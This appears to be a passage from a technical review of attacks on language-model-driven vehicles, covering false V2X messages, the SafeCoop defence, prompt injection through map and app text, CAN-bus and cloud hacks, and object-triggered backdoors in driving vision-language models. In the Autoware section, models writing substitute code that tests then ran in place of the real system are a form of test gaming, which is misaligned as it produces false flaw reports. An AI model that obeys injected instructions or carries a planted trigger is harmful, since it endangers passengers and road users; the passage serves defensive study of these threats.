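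HUDSON was far too slow for immediate control. GPT-4 took an average of 11.8 seconds to reply, during which a car at 43 km/h travels about 140 metres. Gemma, the fastest of the three models, took 2.4 seconds, or 29 metres. A model with about 8 billion parameters would need only roughly 0.7 seconds to generate a reply as long as GPT-4's on newer hardware, at the memory speed that Parsa and colleagues assume for a 2025 server processor. That might be fast enough to check a doubtful road sign, but not to decide whether to brake for a vehicle that has just disappeared from the data.

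The tests also gave HUDSON an advantage that a patient attacker could remove. Every case began with four moments of correct data, followed by three with the attack, and GPT-4 did better the more correct moments it received. If a false object were present from the start, HUDSON would have no earlier version to compare it with. If an attacker moved the vehicle ahead sideways by a few centimetres at a time, the data from successive moments would not clearly conflict, as with a slowly drifting satellite position. Song and colleagues tested neither case, and their tests were not closed-loop.

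Later research has used parts of HUDSON's approach, such as comparing camera images with satellite tracks, but there is little evidence for current driving models. According to the review *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the only framework that both attacks and defends vision-language-action models deals with robots that handle objects, and nobody has evaluated the broader defences for driving.

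## False messages from other vehicles and from the cloud

An attacker can also send a car false data by radio, without interfering with its sensors. If cars exchange messages in ordinary language, the attacker can report an invented hazard, state a false intention or give bad advice.

### Altered, late and forged messages

Suppose a car at the far end of the roadworks sends the message "A lorry is entering the oncoming lane." An attacker who can change the message on its way could turn it into "The oncoming lane is clear" (altered content). An attacker who can only store and forward the message could hold it back until the lorry is already in the lane (a delay), or send it again ten minutes later, when the lane is empty (a replay). Delayed and replayed messages keep their original wording and mislead only because the receiver takes them to describe the present.

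An attacker who forges an identity sends messages as another car, or as cars that do not exist. Security researchers call inventing several senders a Sybil attack. It can make one false message look like matching reports from several cars.

An attacker can combine these methods, for example by sending a five-second-old message under several invented identities, each with its own position and speed, to imitate a sudden traffic jam. The same effects can arise without an attacker. If road workers leave their roadside unit switched on when they go home, it keeps broadcasting that a lane is closed, much as a replay would.

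Digital signatures stop some of these messages but not others:

| False message | Would a signature check reject it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed on the way | Yes | Not needed |
| False words from a certified sender | No | The car's cameras, other senders |
| Genuine message, delayed | No | A signed sending time, if the delay is long enough |
| Genuine message, replayed | No | A signed sending time, or a record of messages already received |
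| Invented car without a certificate | Yes | Not needed |
| One hacked car using several valid certificates | No | Signals from "different" cars that come from one place |

### What V2X certificates prove

In the US design described in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018), the sending car signs each safety message, and the receiving car verifies the signature before acting on the message. A certificate links the signature's verification key to a device that an authority has enrolled. According to training material from the U.S. Department of Transportation, the certificate shows that the sender is allowed to send that type of message.

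It is tempting to conclude that a signed message can be trusted. The full argument would be:

1. The signature identifies the holder of a key.
2. The key holder is honest, and nobody has compromised its computers.
3. Therefore the content is true.

The signature proves that someone used the secret key, but a thief who copied the key could produce equally valid signatures. It also does not identify a particular car for long, because cars use certificates with pseudonyms and change them so that nobody can track drivers by their certificates. If several of a car's certificates are valid at the same time, someone who hacked the car could use them to pose as several cars.

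No cryptographic check can establish that the key holder is honest. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* states that certificates "prove the device is a trusted actor in the system", which is too strong if taken literally. The same page describes a process for detecting and reporting misbehaviour so that the authority can withdraw a bad actor's permission to send. This process would be unnecessary if a certificate guaranteed honesty. Europe has a technical specification for such reports, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026).

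An honest sender with uncompromised computers can still send false content. Its satellite receiver may have accepted a spoofed position, or its language model may have misread a sign. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper from an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, therefore counts accidental errors as misbehaviour too. A cloud adviser's reply can likewise be false even when it is correctly signed.

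*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) uses a closed-loop traffic simulation, with no language model, to show how a false message can cause a collision. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second (166 km/h). The car behind set its own speed from this report, accelerated almost from rest and hit the stationary car two seconds later at about 24 km/h.

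In another case, a stationary attacker falsely reported that it was accelerating, and car A behind it began to move. Car A then accurately reported its own movement, which caused car B to move as well. Car B had received a true message from an honest sender, so checking whether that message was true could not have exposed the attack.

The simulation contained 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 sent false messages and 150 others acted on what they received. Collisions rose from 66 without an attack to 105 when attackers falsified speeds and related data, but only 17 of the 105 involved a car that was acting on a false message at that moment. When attackers replayed messages, there were 61 collisions, slightly fewer than without an attack. The researchers ran one traffic scenario with fixed random settings, so small differences like this mean little.

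Gaber and colleagues switched off message signing, but a certified attacker could have signed the same false messages. A more important limitation is that they also switched off the simulator's check for a safe following distance while a car was acting on a message. A real car's radar might have prevented the collision with the stationary car.

Cars that share sensor data have a similar weakness. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports attacks that altered the shared data so that a neighbouring vehicle appeared to be in the victim's lane. In closed-loop simulations without a language model, the victim braked on nine of 12 clear roads, losing an average of 52% of its speed within a second.

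### SafeCoop

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied false messages between cars driven by language models. Its 32 closed-loop scenarios in CARLA each had four such cars among other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini chose each car's actions, and messages had a range of 200 metres.

Each message described the scene, the objects in it, where the car was heading and what it intended to do. It also gave the car's position, speed and direction as numbers. The receiver had to convert the descriptions to its own viewpoint, because a pedestrian to the right of an oncoming car is to the left of the receiving car. A language model turned each phrase into an object, a distance, an angle and a level of confidence. A geometric calculation then converted these to the receiver's position, and the model wrote a new sentence. The model guessed a distance of about 5 metres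 for a word such as "nearby", so a vague but accurate message could end up with a wrong distance.

The researchers simulated four types of attack:

- **Dropped messages.** Some or all of a message never arrived, as it might not under jamming.
- **Delayed or replayed messages.** The receiver got an old message instead of the current one or alongside it.
- **False content.** A language model invented emergencies, moved objects by tens of metres or added unsafe instructions to a car's stated intention. Some attacks also added small errors to the numbers.
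- **Forged identities.** Invented cars sent further false messages to support another attack.

Gao and colleagues left encryption and other protections in the communication system to future work. If cars signed their messages, an outsider could no longer change the content unnoticed, and the results for false content would apply mainly to certified cars that an attacker controls.

SafeCoop's defence uses a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, to check each sender in three ways. First, the model checks the meaning of the message for harmful information or signs of malicious intent. Second, it compares the message with the receiving car's front-camera image. Third, it checks whether the message is consistent with those of all other cars, the receiver's own observations and the sender's previous report.

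### One message and its trust score

Each check produces a score from 1 to 5. Gao and colleagues call it a trust score, but a higher number means more suspicion. The meaning and camera checks each use the highest score that any part of the message receives, whereas the agreement check averages its three comparisons. The overall score is

s = (s_meaning + s_camera + s_agreement) / 3

and the car discards the sender's messages if s is above 2.5.

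Suppose the car at the roadworks receives the message "The oncoming lane is clear, go now", while its camera shows a lorry in that lane. The following scores are invented to illustrate the formula. The meaning check gives the description 1 and the urgent instruction 3, so its score is 3. The camera check gives 5 because of the lorry. The agreement check gives 4 for conflict with other cars, 5 for conflict with the receiver's own observations and 3 for a sudden change from the sender's last message, which average 4. The overall score is (3 + 5 + 4) / 3 = 4, so the car discards the message.

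If a bend hides the lorry from every honest car, nothing contradicts the message. The camera check then gives 1, and the agreement check averages 1, 1 and 3 to get about 1.7.

| Message | Meaning | Camera | Agreement | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lane is clear", lorry visible | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 | Discarded |
| "Lane is clear", lorry hidden | 3 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Accepted |
| Openly dangerous instruction, no conflict with the scene | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | Accepted |

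The hidden lorry is the harder problem, because cars exchange messages largely to learn about things they cannot see, while the camera check works best on messages about things in view.

The openly dangerous instruction shows a flaw in the formula. Gao and colleagues use the highest score within the meaning check so that a single dangerous phrase is enough to flag a sender. But averaging the three checks defeats that purpose, since a 5 from one check and a 1 from each of the others average only 2.3. A developer could fix this by discarding any message that gets a 5 from any check, though this would cause more false alarms.

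Forged identities weaken the comparison among senders. In a group of four, each car hears from three others. If one of them is an attacker who invents three more cars, the receiver gets four false messages and two honest ones. SafeCoop's comparison with the receiver's own observations is meant to compensate for this, but it cannot help when the messages concern a lorry the receiver cannot see.

### What the driving scores measure

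The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route that a car completes by a penalty for each collision or violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and hitting a fixed object by 0.65. A car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle therefore scores 60, the same as a car that stops without incident after 60% of its route.

The results below are averages over the 32 scenarios. The last column is the sum of the rates Gao and colleagues report for collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects.

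| Condition | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.94 | 72.07 | 1.03 |
| No cooperation | 34.72 | 55.71 | 2.44 |
| Dropped messages | 39.60 | 58.02 | 2.85 |
| Delayed or replayed messages | 42.30 | 58.08 | 1.70 |
| False content | 30.31 | 42.63 | 1.41 |
| False content, with defence | 51.27 | 62.53 | 1.28 |
| False content and forged identities | 35.13 | 49.32 | 1.36 |
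| False content and forged identities, with defence | 52.62 | 65.27 | 1.06 |

Cars that received false content had lower driving scores than cars whose messages were dropped, but half as many collisions per kilometre. Their scores were low mainly because they completed only 43% of their routes. Invented emergencies may have made them stop or brake repeatedly, although Gao and colleagues do not break down the causes. Which attack is worse therefore depends on whether an operator cares more about preventing injuries or finishing trips.

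Dropped messages also led to slightly more collisions than no cooperation did. Cars in that test sometimes received only fragments, such as an intention without a position, which may be harder for a language model to use safely than no message. The researchers did not test partial and complete loss separately, so this explanation is a guess.

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that the smaller differences in driving score may not be reliable. They gave cars without cooperation up to 4,096 meaningless characters in place of messages, and the score rose from 34.72 to 40.02. This 5.3-point rise is larger than the 4.4-point gap between false content and no cooperation, so the evidence that false content is worse than no messages is weak. The drop of almost 26 points from honest messages to false content is much more convincing.

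The meaningless characters may also explain why forged identities did not strengthen the attack. The score was 30.31 with no forged senders, 35.13 with three, 37.78 with ten and 35.51 with 20. Gao and colleagues suggest that longer input lets the model do more computation before it answers, which helps even if the extra text is useless or false. If they are right, the benefit may not carry over to real roads, because their simulator paused until every model had answered, while a real car keeps moving as its model processes the extra text.

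The defence raised the score under false content by 21 points, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. The defended cars also scored well above cars that did not cooperate, which is a good reason to filter messages instead of ignoring them all. However, the researchers did not test the defence with only honest messages, so the harm from false alarms in normal driving is unknown.

### Replays and slow checks

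SafeCoop's defence was weakest against delayed and replayed messages. It detected them with an F1 score of 33.43%, compared with 62.25% for false content and 67.32% for false content with forged identities. The driving score rose only from 42.30 to 46.26.

The meaning check alone reached an F1 score of 14.72% for replayed messages, which is unsurprising because their content isn't malicious. Adding the camera check raised the score to 28.61%, and then adding the agreement check raised it to 33.43%. A scene often changes little in a few seconds, so an old description can still match the camera image.

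A language model is a poor tool for detecting old messages. As with late cloud advice, simple software can reject a message that is too old, provided that the signature covers the sending time and the clocks are synchronized. Gao and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and message sequence numbers, though a timestamp check would miss a delay shorter than the permitted age.

The checks were also too slow. The researchers compared six models as defenders against false content with forged identities:

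| Defending model | F1 (%) | Time for all checks (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.51 | 3.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.32 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.35 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.48 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6.85 | 1.01 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 10 metres in 0.73 seconds and 43 metres in 3.10 seconds. Gao and colleagues put the requirement for real-time use at 20 to 500 milliseconds, and none of the models met it. The three checks ran in parallel, and the camera check took longest because the model had to process images. The simulator waited for the answers, so the driving scores do not include the effect of this delay.

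Developers have since replaced all six models. The large gap between GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions suggests that detection depends heavily on the model, so newer models may do considerably better. No published study appears to have repeated SafeCoop with 2026 models.

### Late warnings and lost messages in 2026 simulations

The closest recent test uses true warnings. In *LANTERN*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language driving model to respond to sentences about hidden hazards, such as a pedestrian about to step out from behind a large vehicle. They then tested it in closed loop on 120 hazardous routes in the CARLA simulator, with and without the warnings. The car collided on 41.7% of the routes without warnings and on none with them.

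The researchers also changed the warnings in ways that resemble attacks, although they had no attacker in mind:

| Warning | Collisions (% of routes) | Car blocked or timed out (% of routes) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 5.8 |
| Sent late | 14.9 | 7.6 |
| Continued for 10 seconds too long | 0 | 29.7 |
| Position wrong by 2 metres | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 25.7 | 5.9 |

Late warnings caused collisions, while outdated ones mostly held the car up. This fits the roadworks case, where a delayed report of the lorry is dangerous but a replayed one only makes the car wait. A replay would also be dangerous if the old message had reported a clear lane.

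More surprisingly, paraphrasing a warning removed much of its benefit. Liu and colleagues had trained the model on a fixed sentence for each type of hazard. An attacker could therefore make a warning less useful by rewording it, without adding anything false. Carmakers that use different phrases could cause the same problem by accident. *LANTERN* does not show how the model responds to a warning about a hazard that does not exist, because the routes without hazards had no warnings.

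Lost messages can do much less harm if the car has a good fallback. *SwarmDrive* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a junction with a blocked view, where small language models in nearby cars shared which actions they favoured. If no replies arrived within 200 milliseconds, a car used its own model's judgment. The cars got through without a collision or other failure in 95.3% of runs with no lost messages, 85.9% with 20% lost and 76.9% with 40% lost, compared with 68.9% for a car on its own. The simulation was a simplified prototype of one junction and included no attackers.

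A lying sender could do more damage to this system than a jammer. *SwarmDrive* combines the cars' preferences in a weighted average, and the weight of car j is

w_j = (1/d_j) / Σ (1/d_k)

where d_j is its distance from the point where paths cross. The idea is that the nearest car has the best view. But each car reports its own position. If three honest cars are 20 metres away and an attacker claims to be 2 metres away, the attacker gets 77% of the total weight. Qiu and colleagues leave methods for judging which senders to trust to future work.

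### Hostile text from apps, maps and cloud services

Some of SafeCoop's false messages contained instructions as well as false facts. Such instructions can also reach a driving model through ordinary internet services, without any V2X radio.

The software around a language model joins text from several sources into one input, or prompt. For a driving decision, the sources might be the developer's standing instructions, a description of the scene, a passenger's request, a note from the map service and a message from a phone app. If a stranger has written an instruction into a restaurant's description, the map service may deliver it over an encrypted connection from a genuine server. The model then receives it alongside the developer's instructions and may confuse the two. A roadside sign can cause the same confusion, but here the attacker does not have to be near the car or make the words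 readable to a camera.

Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, list further places where free text enters traffic systems. They include text fields in hazard messages, advisories from roadside units, maintenance notices and navigation updates. The standard messages that report a car's position and speed consist mainly of numbers, so they offer little room for instructions. Dewangan and Msahli express the problem as

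VERIFY(x′) = true, but f(x′) is unsafe

where x′ is a message with hostile text and f is the system that processes it. The message passes the signature check and still leads to an unsafe output.

*RoboDriveVLM* tested injected text by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to disregard everything else and reply with a meaningless word. The researchers name hacked cloud interfaces, infotainment systems, third-party apps and navigation software as possible routes for such text, but they inserted the sentence directly, without attacking any of these. The test was open-loop and used 5,689 frames of recorded street data. The researchers rebuilt two earlier driving systems, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, on the same base model as their own.

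| System | Frames with no usable path | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM | 673 | 12 |
| OpenEMMA | 2,490 | 44 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 2,784 | 49 |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 2,916 | 51 |
| RoboDriveVLM, after adaptation | 32 | 0.6 |

Lidar and radar gave no protection, because the attack changed what the model wrote, not what it detected. These systems produce their paths as text, so if the model writes something else, the car has no path to follow. The researchers suggest that DriveVLM did better because it answers several questions in turn, so a sentence inserted once has less effect.

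The collision figures for this test are misleading because they leave out frames with no usable path. For RoboDriveVLM with all its sensors, the collision rate fell from 0.14% to 0.10% under attack, so the attack seemed to make driving safer. The researchers tried to correct this by multiplying the change in the collision rate by one plus the share of unusable answers. The corrected figure for this system is 101% of normal, so the attack still appears to have had almost no effect, even though half the paths were missing.

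Adapting the model to the various kinds of corruption reduced the failures to 32, but the researchers did this before the test with 32 samples of the test data. The model may have learned to ignore the particular sentence used in the test, and the test does not show whether it would resist a different one.

A model can give an unusable answer even when nobody has attacked the car. When the researchers added ordinary passenger conversation to the prompt, OpenEMMA failed to give a usable path in 2,919 frames, more than under the deliberate attack. RoboDriveVLM with all its sensors had no such failures, but spoken commands from a driver, some of them illegal, raised its collision rate from 0.14% to 0.23%. On the road, a plausible but dangerous path could be worse than no path, since software can easily recognise a missing path and switch to a fallback.

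By contrast, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 hardly changed its path when Teymoorianfard and colleagues gave it malicious instructions in clean text. The models, the instructions and the methods of producing a path all differed, so neither result predicts how a particular production car would respond.

Dewangan and Msahli propose a system that filters incoming text, lets the model consult only signed documents and restricts its answers to a fixed format with permitted actions. Other software checks each answer before anything acts on it. The added checks took up to 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases, but the system covers only advisory services, not direct control of a car. The reported success rates are hard to use because Dewangan and Msahli give 0.6% in one place and imply more than 34% in another for unprotected models in the same set of 500 simulated attacks.

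The fixed format would still be useful, because it would stop the meaningless word in the *RoboDriveVLM* test from reaching the rest of the car. However, hostile text could still make the model choose a permitted action at the wrong time, such as "proceed" when a lorry is coming.

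## Hacking of the vehicle, its cloud services and the language model

A false message works only if the receiving system accepts it. An attacker who controls that system can issue harmful commands directly, without having to deceive it.

### Controlling a system or deceiving it

An attacker who compromises a system controls part of it, while one who deceives it controls only what it receives. An engineer could tell the two apart by restoring a misbehaving component to the software, keys and accounts its maker intended, then giving it the same inputs again. The mistake would recur if the component had been deceived and disappear if it had been compromised. After a complete reinstallation, a car that had turned in response to a planted advertisement would turn again, whereas a hacked cloud adviser would stop sending false advice.

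A stolen password is a compromise even if the thief changes no software, because the thief has an employee's access until the company resets the account. A backdoor in the model is harder to classify. If someone planted it during training, the maker's master copy contains it, and reinstalling that copy does not remove it. It is still a compromise, because an attacker chose part of the model's behaviour, but the maker may have no clean copy to compare it with.

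Injecting text into the model's input usually counts as deception, because the model still works as its developer built it and behaves normally again once the text is removed. The injected text would lead to a compromise if it made a cabin assistant reveal a password or permanently store the attacker's instruction.

Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*. They classify a false GPS signal as spoofing, and malicious code delivered through a software update as elevation of privilege, which means gaining rights the attacker should not have. They also score 42 threats using their own judgment, but the scores are a poor guide to priorities. Flooding the vehicle's internal network gets 3.0, while denial of service on the CAN bus, which is much the same attack, gets 3.8. Hijacking the brakes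 gets 3.4, less than a leak of cloud data, because the average gives damage no more weight than how easily an attacker could discover the flaw.

### From the entertainment unit to the CAN bus

Two computers handle most of a typical car's outside connections. The entertainment unit runs the screen and often the cabin assistant, and the telematics unit contains the cellular modem. Both also exchange data with the rest of the car. The entertainment unit may use the car's speed to adjust the volume, and the telematics unit has to pass on the command when the owner unlocks the doors from a phone app.

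An attacker who wants to reach the brakes this way must first run software on one of these units, usually by exploiting a flaw in a program that processes outside data. That software needs permission to send CAN messages, which an ordinary app on the screen lacks. The messages must reach the section of wiring that the steering and brake units use. Finally, those units must accept the command under the current conditions. For example, a steering unit may accept commands from the parking assistant at walking pace but not on a motorway.

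Many cars have a gateway, a control unit that connects the sections of wiring and forwards only the messages on a list set by its maker. Every unit on a CAN bus receives every message on it, so without a gateway a false brake command from the entertainment unit could reach the brakes and look the same as a real one. A gateway keeps the command within the entertainment section. The following table shows how a gateway might treat messages from a hacked entertainment unit in a hypothetical car.

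| Message from the hacked unit | Gateway's response | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or brake command | Blocks it | A flaw in the gateway itself |
| Flood of meaningless messages | Keeps it out of the driving section | The entertainment section stops working |
| Request to unlock the doors | Forwards it | A thief gets in |
| Assistant's request to pull over | Forwards it | The car stops in a bad place |

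The gateway blocks commands that the entertainment unit never needs to send, but it can't distinguish a passenger's permitted request from an attacker's. Each new function that a maker gives the cabin assistant adds to the list of permitted commands. For example, XPENG's assistant can have the car pull over, so some route from the cabin to the driving system has to stay open for that request.

A gateway also offers little protection if the attacker controls the driving computer. That computer normally sends steering and brake commands, so false commands from it look exactly like the ones the gateway should forward. In an LLM-driven vehicle, the same computer may run the driving model and receive new versions of it from the maker's server.

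### The 2015 Jeep Cherokee and later tests

The best-known attack along this route predates language models in cars. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over the entertainment unit of a Jeep Cherokee through its cellular connection. The unit's main processor could not send CAN messages, but it could install new software on a neighbouring chip that could send them over the wiring for driving commands. The researchers replaced that chip's software, which was the only barrier between the entertainment unit and the driving controls.

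gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot*, writes that they took control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. The control was real but partial, since their steering commands worked only in reverse. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States for a software update, as Öz (2026) recounts in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*. The researchers had demonstrated the attack on a single model, but the recall had to cover every vehicle with the flaw.

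Two more recent attacks reached different parts of a Tesla's systems. In March 2024, at a hacking contest in Vancouver, the French company Synacktiv used a flaw in a Tesla control unit to gain control of a vehicle CAN bus. In January 2026, at Pwn2Own Automotive, a related contest in Tokyo, Synacktiv gained full control of a Tesla entertainment system through its USB port. This required physical access, and controlling the entertainment system does not by itself give control of the brakes. Neither attack involved a language model. Contestants attack production hardware on a bench, so the results show that the flaws were real, but not what would have happened to a moving car.

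### Language models that search for flaws

A language model can also help an attacker or a defender find weaknesses in a car's software. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can identify suspicious code in Autoware, an open-source system for automated driving, and then demonstrate that the weakness is real.

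They first used conventional analysis to find places where outside data might influence a driving decision. Of the 2,274 data checks they found in the code, 1,789 tested whether a value was within a range, but only 22 tested whether data was too old. Many values may not need an age check, so the low count doesn't prove that any are missing, but it suggests where an attacker might try delayed or replayed data. Autoware's programs also exchange messages through a system that may let an unknown program join unless someone enforces a security policy, much as a CAN bus accepts messages from any unit.

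Haque and colleagues selected 740 places in the code. For each one, two language models wrote a small test program to run that code with many unusual inputs, once with details from the analysis and once without. If a test program failed to compile, the model received the error messages and had up to three attempts to fix it.

| Stage | Test programs | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the two models | 2,960 | 100 |
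| Compiled at the first attempt | 701 | 24 |
| Compiled after repair | 1,575 | 53 |
| Ran | 652 | 22 |
| Crashed | 37 | 1 |
| Confirmed a weakness in Autoware | 0 | 0 |

The repairs often defeated the purpose of the test. When a program couldn't find a part of Autoware, the stronger model tended to write a simple substitute, which the program then tested instead. All 37 crashes happened in these substitutes, so a tool that counted crashes would have reported 37 possible flaws in software it had not tested.

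The study shows that connecting a test to a large driving system was harder for these models than inventing hostile inputs. It does not show that Autoware is secure, because very few of the programs exercised its real code. It also does not show that language models can't validate attacks. Both models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and far stronger ones were available by August 2026. Each program also ran for only 60 seconds of a planned 600. The tests used only software, and the study makes no claim about a physical car.

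Models seem better at the earlier step of finding suspicious code. In *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026), language models with added knowledge of vehicle security found up to 76% of 46 known weakness locations in Autoware (about 35) and did much better than conventional tools. An engineer or attacker who already knows how to build Autoware could use such a list to write the tests by hand.

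### The 413 reported vulnerabilities

Many weaknesses are in software outside the car. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. They drew mainly on the US National Vulnerability Database and sorted the vulnerabilities by affected software, severity and the development stage at which each flaw arose. *Software Quality Journal* published the study on 12 September 2026.

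According to Öz, external applications made up the largest category:

| Software affected | Share (%) | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| External applications | 36.2 | 150 |
| Chip systems and embedded software | 23.5 | 97 |
| Telematics | 14.8 | 61 |
| All other categories | 25.5 | 105 |

The external software includes phone apps, websites and cloud services. Basu says its share has nearly tripled since the previous decade, which would put the earlier share at about 12% or 13% if both periods used the same categories. gHale quotes her as surprised by how basic some of the weaknesses are, such as passwords that nobody changed after installation. The University of Gothenburg's announcement, *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*, describes the increase as a shift from the car's own computers to connected services. But external applications are still a minority, and chip systems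 and telematics together account for slightly more, at 38.3%.

*Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating, but a rating describes what an attacker could do under the right conditions. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The study cannot establish how many cars attackers could hack or have hacked.

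Totals also depend heavily on what researchers count. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, an earlier seven-year analysis by Basu and Staron, found 1,663 vulnerabilities, or about 240 a year. The newer study found 150 a year, but the difference may come from the selection rules rather than safer software. Public databases may also undercount cloud flaws, because carmakers have less reason to register a flaw they can fix on their own servers without customers installing anything.

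In the newer study, the researchers also scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and identified 827 vulnerable libraries (pieces of ready-made code). Some libraries appeared in several projects, so one flaw could affect several products. Nordqvist points out that a car with related software may not contain the vulnerable version, or may never use the faulty part. Flaws in chips spread in a similar way, because several carmakers often buy the same chips. In *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu traced 180 flaws in automotive chip software to 16 root causes and found that some important modules went unrepaired for a long time.

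### Why one server flaw can reach a whole fleet

In January 2025 the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in an employee website for Subaru's Starlink connected-car service. Someone who took over an employee's account could look up a customer by details such as a number plate, then see where the car had been, unlock it and start it remotely. The service covered cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. The researchers tested the flaw only on cars whose owners had agreed, and Subaru fixed it within a day of their report.

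In August 2025, another security researcher, Eaton Zveare, described a similar problem in the dealer portal of a carmaker he did not name. He created an administrator account with access to more than 1,000 US dealers. With a friend's permission, he linked the friend's car to an account he controlled, which would let him unlock the car with a phone app.

None of the three researchers had to break a car's security. The car accepted commands from its maker's server, as it should, and the server accepted commands from an account with sufficient rights. Encryption between the server and the car would not have stopped the attacker, because it would have protected the attacker's command in the same way as the owner's. Such a server can reach many cars because it holds the records that link each car to its owner and has standing permission to send commands to all of them.

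| What the attacker controls | Cars within reach | What each additional car requires |
|---|---|---|
| One car's USB port | One | Physical access to that car |
| A flaw in a cellular unit | Cars with the same unit and software | Another connection |
| An administrator account on the maker's server | Every car the account can manage | A way to identify the car |
| The server that distributes updates | Every car that accepts the update | Almost nothing |

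An attack can reach many cars without giving much control over them. The Subaru flaw affected far more cars than an attack through a USB port would, but it gave no control of steering or brakes. A compromised update server could give an attacker both wide reach and that kind of control, so makers protect updates with a separate signature. If the signing key is stored elsewhere, an attacker who takes over the server can withhold updates but cannot make cars accept a forged one.

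A hacked cloud adviser would give an attacker more power than a hacked website that unlocks doors, but less than a hacked update server. The attacker could send bad recommendations to every car that consults the adviser, or only to cars at one junction, which the maker would be less likely to notice. The damage would depend on which recommendations each car's own software rejected. A server that only answers questions about ambiguous roadworks gives an attacker less power than one whose recommendations the car follows without checking.

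Some cloud compromises expose personal data without affecting driving. In December 2024 it became public that location data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda cars had been openly accessible for months, along with owners' contact details. The fault was in the cloud service that received data from the cars. gHale reports that an ethical hacking group found the leak after a whistleblower's tip, and that the company closed it before attackers used it.

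### How someone can change a driving model

An attacker may be able to change the model without hacking any car. They could alter part of the training data so that the model learns an unwanted response to a trigger. A supplier or a dishonest employee could train this response into the model directly and deliver the altered weights, the stored numbers that determine the model's output. An intruder could also replace the weights later, on the maker's server or in the car.

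A backdoor has to produce the attacker's response to the trigger and leave everything else alone. Training can pursue both aims at once by minimising

L = (1 − α) L_normal + α L_trigger

where L_normal measures the model's errors on ordinary examples, L_trigger measures how far its answers to triggered examples are from the ones the attacker wants, and α sets the balance. If α is too high, the model gives the attacker's answer everywhere and fails its first safety test. If α is too low, it may not learn the trigger.

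The change to the weights can be small. A common training method keeps the original weights W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W = W₀ + BA. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, two matrices of width 8 contain about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the layer's 16.8 million. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of a clean version would reveal even a change this small, but only if the maker has the clean version's fingerprint.

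An attacker can also alter the tools the model uses without changing its weights. *FuncPoison* (2025) considers driving systems in which several language-model agents call functions from a shared library, for example to detect objects or predict paths. The agents choose functions by their written descriptions, so an attacker who can add to the library can write a description that makes an agent select a malicious function. Checking the model's weights would not reveal the attack, because the compromise is in the library.

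### A red balloon

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye et al., 2024) studies backdoors triggered by everyday objects. The attacker is assumed to be a company that supplies a carmaker with a vision-language model. The model gives sensible advice until a particular object, such as a red balloon, appears, and then recommends sudden braking or acceleration.

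The researchers used image-editing software to add trigger objects to 3,000 street images and changed the answers paired with them. They trained the models on both the altered and the original pairs. The originals were essential because models trained without them recommended the dangerous manoeuvre in almost every scene, with or without the trigger.

LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two general vision-language models, were tested on 1,000 other images with the triggers edited in. The table shows how often each model recommended the attacker's manoeuvre.

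| Trigger | LLaVA, brake (%) | LLaVA, accelerate (%) | MiniGPT-4, brake (%) | MiniGPT-4, accelerate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Balloon | 80.4 | 89.5 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Football | 70.5 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| Rose | 67.6 | 70.1 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 64.7 |

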